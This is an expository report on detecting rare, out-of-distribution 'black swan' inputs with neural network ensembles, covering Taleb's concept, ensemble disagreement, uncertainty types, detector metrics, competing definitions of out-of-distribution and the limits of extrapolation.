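# Detecting Black Swans with Neural Network Ensembles

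## Black swans, training data and neural ensembles

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It usually works well on inputs that resemble those examples, but it still returns an answer when given a new kind of input, and that answer often looks just as confident. Research on black swans in machine learning deals with cases where the new input is also rare and a wrong answer has serious consequences. One proposed safeguard is to train a group of networks, called an ensemble, on the same examples and raise an alarm when their predictions differ widely.

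### Taleb's black swan

Before Europeans reached Australia, they had seen only white swans and assumed there were no others. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb named a class of events after the black swan. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) gives these events three attributes. They lie outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to them, they have an extreme impact, and people afterwards put together explanations that make them look predictable. His examples include the events of 1914, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the Internet, so a black swan need not be a disaster.

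Whether an event is unexpected depends on the observer. Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, described a chicken that expects food from the man who has always fed it, until the day he wrings its neck. Taleb's version, in the chapter *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, has a turkey. People feed it every day for a thousand days, and each feeding strengthens its expectation of the next. Just before Thanksgiving they kill it. The turkey is most confident on the last evening, when it is in the most danger. The killing surprises the turkey but not the butcher. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to the book's second edition, Taleb insists that there is no "objective Black Swan" for all observers. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

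More data of the same kind, such as another thousand feedings, would only have made the turkey more confident. It needed a different kind of information, which someone else had.

That situation is common in machine learning, where the people who build a model often know of dangers that are missing from their data. A gray swan is an event known to be possible but absent from the training data. Gray and black swans are equally new to the network, but its builders can construct a test for a gray swan because they can describe it.

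### How a network learns from examples

Mathematically, a network is a function that turns an input *x* into a prediction *ŷ*. The input might be a photograph and the prediction a label, or both might be plain numbers. The function contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and training is the search for good ones. In the notation of Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an introductory textbook, the training data are *N* pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), each an input with its correct answer. A loss function scores how far the predictions are from those answers. For numerical predictions a common choice is the mean squared error:

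loss = (1/*N*) × Σ (*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The parameters start at random values. The training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The formula refers only to inputs that are among the examples. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the consequence with a model fitted to a sine curve using only inputs between −π and π. The model follows the curve within that range, but its predictions are wrong outside it, even though the curve continues in the same pattern.

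Functions that fit the same training examples can nearly agree between those examples and still differ widely outside them. Suppose there are three examples, at *x* = −0.5, −0.25 and 0, and a smooth curve passes through all three. Now add the term *c* · *x*(*x* + 0.25)(*x* + 0.5) to that curve, where *c* is any number. The term is zero at each of the three inputs, so the new curve also fits perfectly and has the same loss. Between the examples, the size of the added term never exceeds about 0.006 times that of *c*. At *x* = 0.5 it is 0.375 times *c*, about sixty times as much, and at *x* = 1 it is about three hundred times as much. The near-agreement between the examples depends on the curves being smooth, since a sufficiently jagged one could pass through all three points and do anything in between. Neural networks have the same kind of freedom, and the function that training produces depends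 on the network's design, its random starting parameters and the details of the search.

### Training distribution, support and modes

The training distribution is the process that produced the training data. Its support is the set of inputs that this process can produce. For a camera on a car that only drives in California, the support includes many street scenes and few blizzards. Inputs that the process produced are in-distribution and others are out-of-distribution (OOD), though researchers draw this line in several incompatible ways.

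Wabartha, Durand, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020) brought Taleb's idea to neural ensembles in *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks*, which includes a one-dimensional example. The true curve has two peaks, one between −0.5 and 0 and the other to the right of zero. The ten training points all have inputs between −0.5 and 0, so they cover only the first peak. If the process that generates inputs can return any number in that interval and none outside it, the interval is the support.

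Each peak is a mode, a distinct cluster or regime of the data. In other settings a mode might be a type of storm or a phase of a financial market. The peak on the right is an unseen mode, one that exists in the world but has no examples in the training data. A network could fit all ten points exactly, with zero training loss, and continue to the right as a flat line, a downward slope, or a second peak of any height.

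A mode inside the support can also go unseen because the sample is too short to include it. If an event has a one in 5,000 chance of happening on any given day, a record of 1,000 days has about an 82% chance of containing no instance of it. Taleb (2008) estimates in *The Fourth Quadrant* that measuring the frequency of such an event takes at least 15,000 days of data, and that most samples from processes prone to black swans will contain none. Someone who looks only at the record cannot distinguish an impossible event from one that has not happened yet.

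### Ensembles and disagreement

In the same essay, Taleb describes what he calls the inverse problem. People observe events but never the probability distribution behind them, and many distributions fit the same events but extrapolate differently. Taleb gives this as a reason to distrust extrapolation, but an ensemble makes use of it. One can train several functions that fit the same data and look at where they disagree outside it.

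The standard method is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). A deep ensemble consists of several networks, five by default, that share the same design but start from different random parameters. Each network, or member, trains separately on the whole dataset, in its own random order. For a new input, every member makes a prediction. The ensemble's answer is the average of these predictions, and the members' disagreement is the spread around that average.

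For numerical predictions, the usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose five members trained on the two-peaked curve return 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 at *x* = −0.2, among the training points. The variance is 0.00004. At *x* = 0.5 they return −0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, and the variance is 0.34, several thousand times larger. An alarm with a threshold between those variances would go off only at the second input.

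Those numbers are invented, and they make the method look good. The loss pushes all members towards the same answers on the training data, but nothing in it pushes them to differ elsewhere. The members share a design and a training procedure. If these lead every member to continue as the same flat line, the variance for inputs beyond zero will be tiny and the alarm will not go off. So disagreement suggests that an input is unfamiliar, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is familiar.

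Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on images of handwritten digits and then gave it images of letters. The members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit and agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain even when the input is of a familiar kind. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with the right model of the world, as with a fair coin. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings differ slightly each time and taking more of them does not make any single reading less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model of the world is right. His example is a classifier trained on a hundred photographs of dogs and one of a cat. It fails on many cats, and more cat photographs would improve it.

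Textbooks, including Valdenegro-Toro's, often define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more information can reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes that definition and the practice of treating disagreement among an ensemble's members as a measurement of epistemic uncertainty.

The distinction matters for a black swan alarm because a blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog is ambiguous but ordinary, and an alarm that goes off for every such photograph is useless. An ensemble offers a way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, which *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, explains for any number of classes. With two classes and four members, all four members might give cat and dog a probability of one half each. Alternatively, two members might put all their probability on cat and the other two all of theirs on dog.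 The averaged prediction is one half for each class in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. But in the first case every member predicts an even split, which indicates that the image is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), whereas in the second the members make confident but conflicting predictions, which indicates epistemic uncertainty.

Mutual information measures this difference. It uses entropy, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have one half each. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the members' own entropies. With two classes, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits when every member gives each class one half, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit when half the members are certain of one class and the other half are certain of the other.

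*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on networks trained to classify small photographs. Mutual information was best at separating familiar images from images of other kinds, though according to the paper, the ranking can change with the type of novelty and the test set-up.

### Scoring a detector

A detector flags an input when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more novel inputs but also raises the false alarm rate, which is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged. Researchers therefore compare detectors using summary scores, the two most common being AUROC and FPR@95.

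AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", is the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, twenty familiar inputs might have disagreement scores equal to the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and five novel ones might have scores of 8.5, 15.5, 19.5, 22 and 25. Pairing each novel input with each familiar one gives 100 pairs. The novel input has the higher score in 8 + 15 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 82 of them, so the AUROC is 0.82.

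FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. A "false positive" here is a novel input wrongly accepted as familiar. Accepting 95% of the twenty familiar inputs means accepting nineteen, so the detector flags every score above 19. It misses the novel inputs that score 8.5 and 15.5, which are two of the five, so its FPR@95 is 40%.

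The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose another detector gives all five novel inputs a score of 18.5. Each scores higher than eighteen of the twenty familiar inputs, so the AUROC rises to 0.90, and by this more popular measure the detector is the better one. But none of the novel inputs scores above the threshold of 19, so the detector misses all five and its FPR@95 is 100%.

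AUROC on OOD inputs is now a standard way to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and ensembles score fairly well on it. In the *probly* (2026) comparison, with a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, a deep ensemble clearly outscored a single network.

### From the turkey to the ensemble

Wabartha and colleagues observe that networks tend to make similar predictions outside their training distribution, which makes an ensemble overconfident there. They also find an effect similar to hindsight. Once a surprising point is added to the training data, retraining fits every member to it, and the new ensemble covers the event as if it had been foreseeable. Elsewhere the ensemble can remain as overconfident as before. Taleb describes a similar pattern after the crash of October 1987, when, he writes, half of America's traders braced for another one every October.

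Ensemble variance does not measure a black swan's impact. A prediction can have a variance of 0.34 whether it is used to sort holiday photographs or steer a car, so the people who set the threshold have to consider the consequences of an error themselves.

An ensemble meant to deal with black swans may have to detect that an input is new, and may also have to give a range of predictions that includes the outcome. Detection only requires the members to disagree more on the new input than on familiar ones. It also fits Taleb's advice to adjust to the existence of black swans rather than try to predict them. Including the outcome is harder because it is a prediction, if a loose one. The five members that ranged from −0.4 to 1.3 at *x* = 0.5 would set off the alarm whatever the true curve does there. Their range would include an unseen peak of 1.2, but if the peak reached 3, all five predictions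 would be far too low even though the alarm was right.

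## Deciding what counts as out-of-distribution

Anyone who builds an alarm for new inputs first has to decide which inputs count as new. So far, this report has called an input out-of-distribution if the training distribution did not produce it. Researchers use at least five other definitions, and which inputs count as out-of-distribution depends on the choice among these six, even in some ordinary cases.

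Suppose a network learns to tell cats from trucks by training on a sample from a large collection that contains only sharp photographs of cats and trucks. About one photograph in 10,000 shows a hairless cat, and by chance the training sample includes none of these. The network then receives three new photographs: a badly blurred cat, a dog, and a hairless cat from the collection.

| An input is OOD if it... | Blurred cat | Dog | Hairless cat |
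|---|---|---|---|
| lies outside the support | yes, if the collection's process cannot produce such blur | yes | no |
| has low density | yes | yes | yes |
| lies outside the convex hull of the training images | almost certainly | almost certainly | almost certainly |
| comes from another source | depends on who took it | yes | no |
| belongs to a new class | no | yes | no |
| is beyond the model's competence | if the network gets it wrong | yes | if the network gets it wrong |

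The dog is the only easy case.

### Source, support and competence

Theorists and most benchmark builders classify an input by where it came from. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a stream of test inputs, each drawn from the training distribution with probability 1 − α and from some other distribution with probability α, with a hidden label recording which. This suits an experimenter who mixed two datasets and so knows the labels. But an input's source may be impossible to determine from the input itself. Suppose one of the training collection's photographers had an unsteady hand and took a blurred picture of a cat, and a stranger with a cheap camera took a picture that matches it pixel for pixel. The photographer's picture is in-distribution and the stranger's is OOD, so no program given only the pixels can classify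 both correctly.

Whether an image is in the support depends only on whether the process could have produced it. If camera noise can in principle produce any pattern of pixels, the support contains every image and nothing is ever OOD. A usable definition must also count images that are possible but extremely improbable as OOD, which requires considering their density.

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) adopt the support definition in *GradPCA*, a paper that introduces a detection method, but argue that in practice an input is in-distribution only if the model can classify it correctly. This is probably the closest of the six definitions to what users care about. It also makes the answer depend on the network, so retraining the network can change whether the hairless cat counts as out-of-distribution. Ordinary but difficult images can count as out-of-distribution too. Many photographs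 in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, show objects from several of its classes at once, and a network may well misclassify these even though it trained on that collection.

### Semantic and covariate shift

The new-class definition depends on the distinction between covariate shift and semantic shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "covariate shift" for a change in the appearance of the inputs that leaves the correct labels the same, as when photographs become cartoons or handwritten characters become typed ones. A semantic shift introduces a class that the network has no label for. The blurred cat is an example of covariate shift, and the dog is an example of semantic shift. The network cannot classify the dog correctly because "dog" is not among its possible answers.

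A user who shows the network a blurred cat wants the answer "cat", but a user who shows it a dog needs an alarm. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design image networks so that shifting an object across the picture barely changes the prediction. Using those predictions to detect changes in appearance works against that design.

Training for detection can also reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues trained one network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a second network on the same photographs and also trained it to be uncertain on a set of outliers. The second network was better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy was more than 10% lower on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

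The distinction fits classifiers best, because a network that predicts numbers has no classes. The unseen second peak in the curve of Wabartha and colleagues, for example, is not obviously a new kind of thing. A storm stronger than any on record is also still a storm, so an alarm that responds only to new classes would miss many black swans.

### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For points on a line, this is the segment from the smallest to the largest, and for points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation. They argue that interpolation almost surely never happens on any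 dataset with more than 100 dimensions (numbers per input), and a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

A weaker requirement shows why. An input inside the hull must at least lie between the smallest and largest training values in each of its numbers. With 1,000 training examples, a new value of a single number does so with probability 999/1,001, or about 99.8%. If 3,072 numbers varied independently, a new input would pass on all of them only about 0.2% of the time, and being inside the hull is much harder than that. (Pixels do not vary independently, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.)

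*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary, so nearly all the data sit at the edge, where the hull of the other points does not reach. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. Similarly, each new point on a circle falls outside the polygon formed by the earlier points.

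Under this definition, almost every ordinary test photograph is OOD, so a detector that used it would have a false alarm rate near 100%. Balestriero and colleagues treat their result as a challenge to the definition, because networks often do well on these inputs.

The convex hull can also contain kinds of input that are missing from the training data. A blurred photograph is an average of slightly shifted copies of the sharp one. Builders often add shifted copies to the training data, so a blurred version of a training image can fall inside the hull while nearly every new sharp photograph falls outside it. Similarly, if the training inputs lie between −1 and −0.5 and between 0.5 and 1, then 0 is inside the hull, even if it belongs to an unseen mode.

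Part of the disagreement is about which numbers should describe an input. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification needs significant extrapolation even with 64 features per image, though the extent of that extrapolation is limited. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) instead uses the activity in a network's last hidden layer, compressed by another network to its few underlying dimensions. It reports that most test inputs were inside the hull in that space, but that being inside did not seem to be the relevant criterion.

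### Density and the odds of being OOD

A probability density *p*(*x*) measures how concentrated a distribution's probability is around *x*. Statisticians look for outliers roughly by flagging inputs with low density, but this also flags inputs that are rare without being out-of-distribution, such as a hairless cat. Li and colleagues separate outlier detection from OOD detection because an unusual input does not necessarily mean that the distribution has changed.

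There is a deeper problem, which Bayes' rule makes visible. Write *p*in for the density of familiar inputs, *p*out for the density of new ones, and α for the share of new inputs in the stream. Then

odds that *x* is OOD = α / (1 − α) × *p*out(*x*) / *p*in(*x*)

The probability that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on its density among familiar inputs, its density among new inputs, and the share of inputs that are new. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow the bell curve N(0,1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and new ones follow N(2,1). The ratio of the new density to the familiar one is e^(2*x* − 2). The inputs −3 and 3 have the same density under the training distribution, about 0.0044, but the ratio is 0.0003 at −3 and 55 at 3. If 1% of inputs are new, the input 3 has a 36% chance of being OOD, and the input −3 has a chance of about three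 in a million.

A worse model of the training data can therefore make a better detector. Suppose the familiar inputs follow a bell curve with centre 0 and variance 1, and someone fits a curve with the same variance but centre μ, then flags inputs that have low density under the fitted curve. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the fitted curve matches the true one, is μ²/2.

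| Centre μ | Divergence from the true curve | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

The exact model scores both tails as equally unusual, although the new inputs come almost entirely from the right. A curve centred too far left has a density that falls from left to right over nearly all the data, so it ranks inputs further right as more unusual, which is the useful order. Li and colleagues note that detection is best when μ goes to minus infinity, where the model is infinitely wrong. Shifting the curve to the right instead makes detection worse. At μ = 1 the divergence is the same as at μ = −1, yet the detector does no better than guessing, and further right it does worse. Which error helps depends on where the new data will be, which can't be learned from the training data.

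The effect also appears outside toy examples. Li and colleagues modelled the internal features of an ImageNet network with one Gaussian cluster per class, then gradually replaced the clusters' measured shape with a round one. As they did this, the Gaussian model fitted familiar images less well but got steadily better at detecting images from new classes.

Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a brightness *x* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If an engineer stores the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes 1/(2*x*), which is 5 for a dark input with *x* = 0.1 and 0.56 for a bright one with *x* = 0.9. If the engineer stores the square root, the density is 2√*x*, which is three times as high for the bright input as for the dark one. A density threshold could therefore flag bright images when the square is stored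 and dark images when the square root is stored, even though the images are the same. The ratio of *p*out to *p*in stays the same because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

One proposed fix is to ask whether an input is typical. In a 10,000-dimensional standard normal distribution, the density is highest at the point where every coordinate is 0, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 100 from that point. The centre is therefore very atypical in its distance but normal in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample. A point with every coordinate equal to 1 has an ordinary distance but a very unusual average. Li and colleagues argue that there is no obvious reason to prefer one feature to the other.

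They conclude that somebody has to choose which differences matter. In their example, the training data cover 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are equal numbers of dogs and cats, a density model that tracks each breed would treat a typical dog as about 100 times more OOD-like than a typical cat. That is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals. A model that tracks only "dog" and "cat" would work much better for them, but a breeder looking for new breeds would need the finer categories.

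### Why no detector works against everything

Any fixed detector divides the possible inputs into those it flags and those it accepts. It has to accept some, because a detector that flags everything can't tell OOD inputs from normal ones. If all the OOD inputs come from the region it accepts, it misses every one of them, which is the core of the no-free-lunch result for OOD detection.

Inputs from a new distribution can usually pass a detector without looking just like the training data. A detector for photographs will accept many images that the process behind the training data could never produce, and the new data can consist of those images. If the detector accepts only images that this process could produce, the new data can still follow a different distribution by containing only one familiar type, such as hairless cats.

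For the same reason, no ranking of detectors holds for all new data. If each of two detectors flags something the other accepts, either can perform better, depending on where the new data fall. Seleznova and colleagues therefore call detection of arbitrary new data an ill-posed problem. They replace it with the task of recovering the support, for which the single best detector is the one that flags everything outside the support.

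It is hard to recover a distribution's support from a finite sample, because a kind of input that is missing from the sample may be impossible or just rare. For example, a sample of 1,000 photographs will usually contain no hairless cat, whether the collection has one in every 10,000 photographs or none. Whether or not a detector built from such a sample flags a hairless cat as out-of-distribution, it will be wrong for one of these two collections.

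### When detection is possible

Deciding what counts as out-of-distribution requires assumptions about the world. Learning theorists study which assumptions are enough for a detector's error to approach the lowest achievable level as training examples accumulate, when none of those examples are out-of-distribution.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general when familiar and new inputs can overlap, and sometimes not even when they cannot. They show that, without overlap, detectors based on fully connected networks can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but the number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has about 7,400 digits. More usefully, their theory supports detecting images that differ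 clearly from the training images in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri obtain more positive results by relaxing the goal from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Under uniform learnability, one can state in advance how many examples are enough to reach a given error for any of the allowed distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still reaches that error and stops, but the number of examples it needs can't be known in advance.

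| Assumption about familiar and new inputs | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap of known width separates the supports | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the densities is smooth | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar support is convex | not in two or more dimensions | no |
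| No overlap, a convex familiar support and a density for familiar inputs | yes | no |

In most of the positive cases, the algorithm accepts an input only if it could not be OOD in any world consistent with the assumptions and the sample. For example, if the gap between familiar and OOD inputs is wider than 0.1, no OOD input can lie within 0.1 of a training example, so the detector can safely accept every input that close and flag the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region.

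The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. In one dimension, if the familiar inputs occupy an interval of length 1, it can be divided into ten cells of width 0.1, with a cell counted as acceptable if it contains at least one training example. However the data are spread among the cells, the expected share of familiar inputs that fall in cells with no example is at most 10/(e × *n*) for *n* examples, which is below 0.4% for 1,000. With twenty numbers per input, cells of the same width would number at least 10²⁰, making the guarantee worthless.

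If the familiar region is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training examples, so the cautious rule is to accept only inputs inside the hull. In high dimensions, this rule accepts almost nothing until the sample is astronomically large. If the data distribution has no density, more examples may never fix the problem. For example, when most of the familiar data lie exactly on the edge of a disc, nearly every new familiar example causes a false alarm, however large the training set is.

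Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this sort. That seems plausible. But whether a gap exists, and how wide it is, depends on inputs that nobody has collected yet, so a builder has to justify any claim about it with knowledge from outside the training data.

### Knight, Taleb and Sornette

In the formula for the odds, the training data help to estimate *p*in but provide almost no information about α or *p*out. The economist Frank Knight drew the relevant distinction in 1921 between risk, which is measurable, like the chance of rolling a six, and uncertainty, which is not. A well-known puzzle illustrates both with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are either all yellow or all black. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the description gives no basis for calculating the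 chance of drawing yellow. A black swan can be even harder to assign a probability to, since it may be like a ball of a colour that nobody listed.

Taleb and Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, disagree about whether the extremes that matter most are unmeasurable. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) starts from power laws, distributions in which very large events are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. If a great earthquake follows the same law as a small one, it is a small one that did not stop, and nothing distinguishes it in advance. Sornette attributes this view to the theory of black swans. He argues that some extremes are too large even for the power law that fits the rest. Paris is several times larger than the pattern of other French cities implies, and when a material under stress finally breaks, it releases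 far more energy than any of the small cracks before. Sornette calls such events dragon-kings and traces them to self-amplifying feedback. Because this mechanism differs from the one behind smaller events, it may produce warning signs.

In his financial example, whether a crash counts as out-of-distribution depends on how the data are described. A one-day fall of 10% in the Nasdaq index happens about once in four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in four million years. Crashes of that size have happened repeatedly in recent decades, because during a crash each loss makes the next more likely. For a detector that receives one daily return at a time, each of the three falls has precedents in the record, but for one that receives whole runs of losses, the crash is far outside it.

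In the essay *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette goes further and writes of "the myth of black swans". Near a tipping point, he argues, systems recover more slowly from shocks, their parts move together more, and fluctuations grow. These signs show that a crisis is becoming likely, but not when it will happen. As evidence, Sornette cites his group's advance warnings of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. He does not say how many warnings were false alarms, so these successes are hard to evaluate.

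Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, tested whether extreme events break the pattern set by other large events. They fitted a power law to the upper tail of insured American catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004. The three largest losses, from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of September 11, all fell within the range expected under that law. For Nasdaq losses between 1971 and 2000, the result depended on the method. Almost all of the largest tenth looked like outliers when they fitted one curve to every run of losses, as Sornette and a colleague had done, but none did when they fitted the same type of curve to the tail alone. They concluded that dragon-kings are "a model dependent feature".

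Taleb and Sornette are partly arguing about different things. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that black swans are not about heavy-tailed distributions, which only make the consequences worse. Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, so a crash that Sornette's instruments detect could still be a black swan for everyone without those instruments. Taleb advises limiting the harm, because one can often measure how fragile something is to a class of events without knowing their probability. Sornette's approach needs a known mechanism and a way to monitor it, and a detector trained only on familiar examples has neither by default. Where a builder has both, the warning signs belong among the network's inputs.

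### Writing the definition down

Since the data don't determine a definition, the people responsible for a system have to write one. It should include the harm done by each kind of error, because this can greatly change which inputs should raise an alarm. An alarm is worthwhile when the odds that an input is OOD exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. In the earlier example, scores follow N(0,1) for familiar inputs and N(2,1) for new ones, and 1% of inputs are new. If the two errors are equally harmful, the best rule is to flag inputs scoring above 3.3, which produces hardly any false alarms but misses 90% of the new inputs. If a miss is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold drops to about 1, and the detector misses 16% of the new inputs and flags 16% of the familiar ones. In 10,000 inputs, that means about 1,600 false alarms and 84 real detections,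 so somebody has to be available to deal with them.

This calculation used known values of α and *p*out. In practice both are judgements, and the statement should record who made them and why. It should also record whose knowledge determines whether an event is a surprise. A blizzard is new to a driving network trained in California but not to a Norwegian driver, who could help identify what the training data lack.

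For the camera on that car, a statement might read as follows:

The alarm must respond to any object in the road that the network has no label for, and to snow that hides the lane markings. It should not go off for glare, rain or unfamiliar paint colours, which the network has to handle correctly and which we test separately. A miss could kill a pedestrian or a passenger. A false alarm makes the car slow down, which annoys the passengers and carries a small risk of a collision from behind. We treat a miss as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm and assume that one scene in 100,000 should trigger the alarm. The safety team chose both figures and will review them after every incident and before the car drives in another state.

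## Why approximating any function does not mean extrapolating

The theorem that neural networks can approximate any function is about which functions a network can represent. It does not cover what a network does after training on a limited range of data, so it does not imply that a large enough network, or at least one member of an ensemble, will continue a curve correctly past that range.

### The universal approximation theorem

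The simplest networks have one layer of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant and applies a fixed curve σ, called the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

*g*(*x*) = *a*₁σ(*w*₁*x* + *b*₁) + … + *a*ₙσ(*w*ₙ*x* + *b*ₙ)

In 1989, George Cybenko proved that such sums can approximate any continuous function when σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar proof the same year. Later theorems cover other activation functions, including the ReLU, σ(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which is now very common. The usual statement is:

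For every continuous function *f*, every compact region *K* and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a network *g* such that |*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in *K*.

The theorem guarantees a network only after someone has chosen a target function *f*, a region and a tolerance, in that order. The target must be continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. The region must be compact, meaning that it includes its edges and does not go on for ever, so the interval from −3 to 3 qualifies but the whole number line does not. Changing any of these choices may require a different and larger network.

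The function *x*² shows why the region must be bounded. The output of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight pieces, because each unit is zero on one side of a breakpoint and a sloping line on the other. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest possible error of a chain of equal-width pieces. For *x*², this error is one eighth of the squared width of a piece. Staying within 0.01 of *x*² requires 22 pieces between −3 and 3, and 43 between −6 and 6. No finite number of pieces is enough on the whole line, because *x*² eventually outgrows any straight line. The number of pieces also rises steeply with the number of inputs. For *d* inputs and a tolerance ε, it is of the order of ε^(−*d*/2), which is 10²⁰ for twenty inputs and a tolerance of 0.01.

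The theorem does not address training data or the search for good parameters. Guo, He and Morel (2026) point out in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that such results cover what networks can represent, not why they generalise from finite data. Training can miss the best network even where data are plentiful. When Rocha and colleagues trained 24 small networks on samples of *x*², each network's largest error was 1.3 to 14.9 times the minimum possible for the number of pieces it used. The theorem gives no guarantee outside *K*.

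### Can a network anticipate an unseen peak?

In *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks*, Wabartha and colleagues found that several kinds of ensemble missed the second peak of a curve. They write, citing Cybenko, that networks "should be able to anticipate any point on the ground truth" but that current methods fail to do so. The quoted claim seems to go beyond approximating a function.

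This is partly right, because the theorem's region need not be the one the data cover. Let *K* be an interval that contains both peaks, and let the true curve be the target. Some network stays within 0.001 of the true curve everywhere on *K*, so it fits all ten training points almost perfectly and also follows the unseen peak.

But the same argument works for every other continuous curve through the ten points. The theorem leads to the right network only if the true curve is used as the target, and the network is unnecessary if that curve is already known.

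So training won't necessarily find the right network, because networks that follow the other curves fit the ten points just as well.

An ensemble also does not necessarily contain a network that follows the unseen peak. Suppose one training run in a hundred produces such a network. An ensemble of five then has about a 5% chance of including one, and an ensemble of fifty about 40%. If the design and training procedure never produce such a network, adding members does not help. Even if the ensemble did include one, nobody could tell from the training data which member it was.

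On a charitable reading, Wabartha and colleagues mean that networks have enough capacity to represent the second peak, so any failure to follow it must come from how people train them. The method they propose changes that training.

### Why the data cannot settle the continuation

One might hope that more data from the same range, or more precise data, would reveal how a curve continues. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, test this idea with a sine curve and a polynomial that imitates it:

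*x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − *x*⁷/5,040 + *x*⁹/362,880

The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine function matches the sine near zero as closely as a polynomial of that degree can. Between −π and π, the two curves differ by at most 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is 11.9 at 2π and 796 at 3π.

If the measurements contain random errors, a gap of 0.007 is hard to detect. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit for normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*. Whatever test someone applies to *n* measurements from the window, for at least one of the two curves its chance of a correct answer is no higher than

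Φ(√*n* × ε / 2*s*)

Here ε is the root-mean-square gap between the curves in the window, and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For measurements spread evenly between −π and π, ε is about 0.0015. With *s* = 0.1 and 1,000 measurements, the limit is 59%, not much better than tossing a coin. With 100,000 measurements it rises to 99%.

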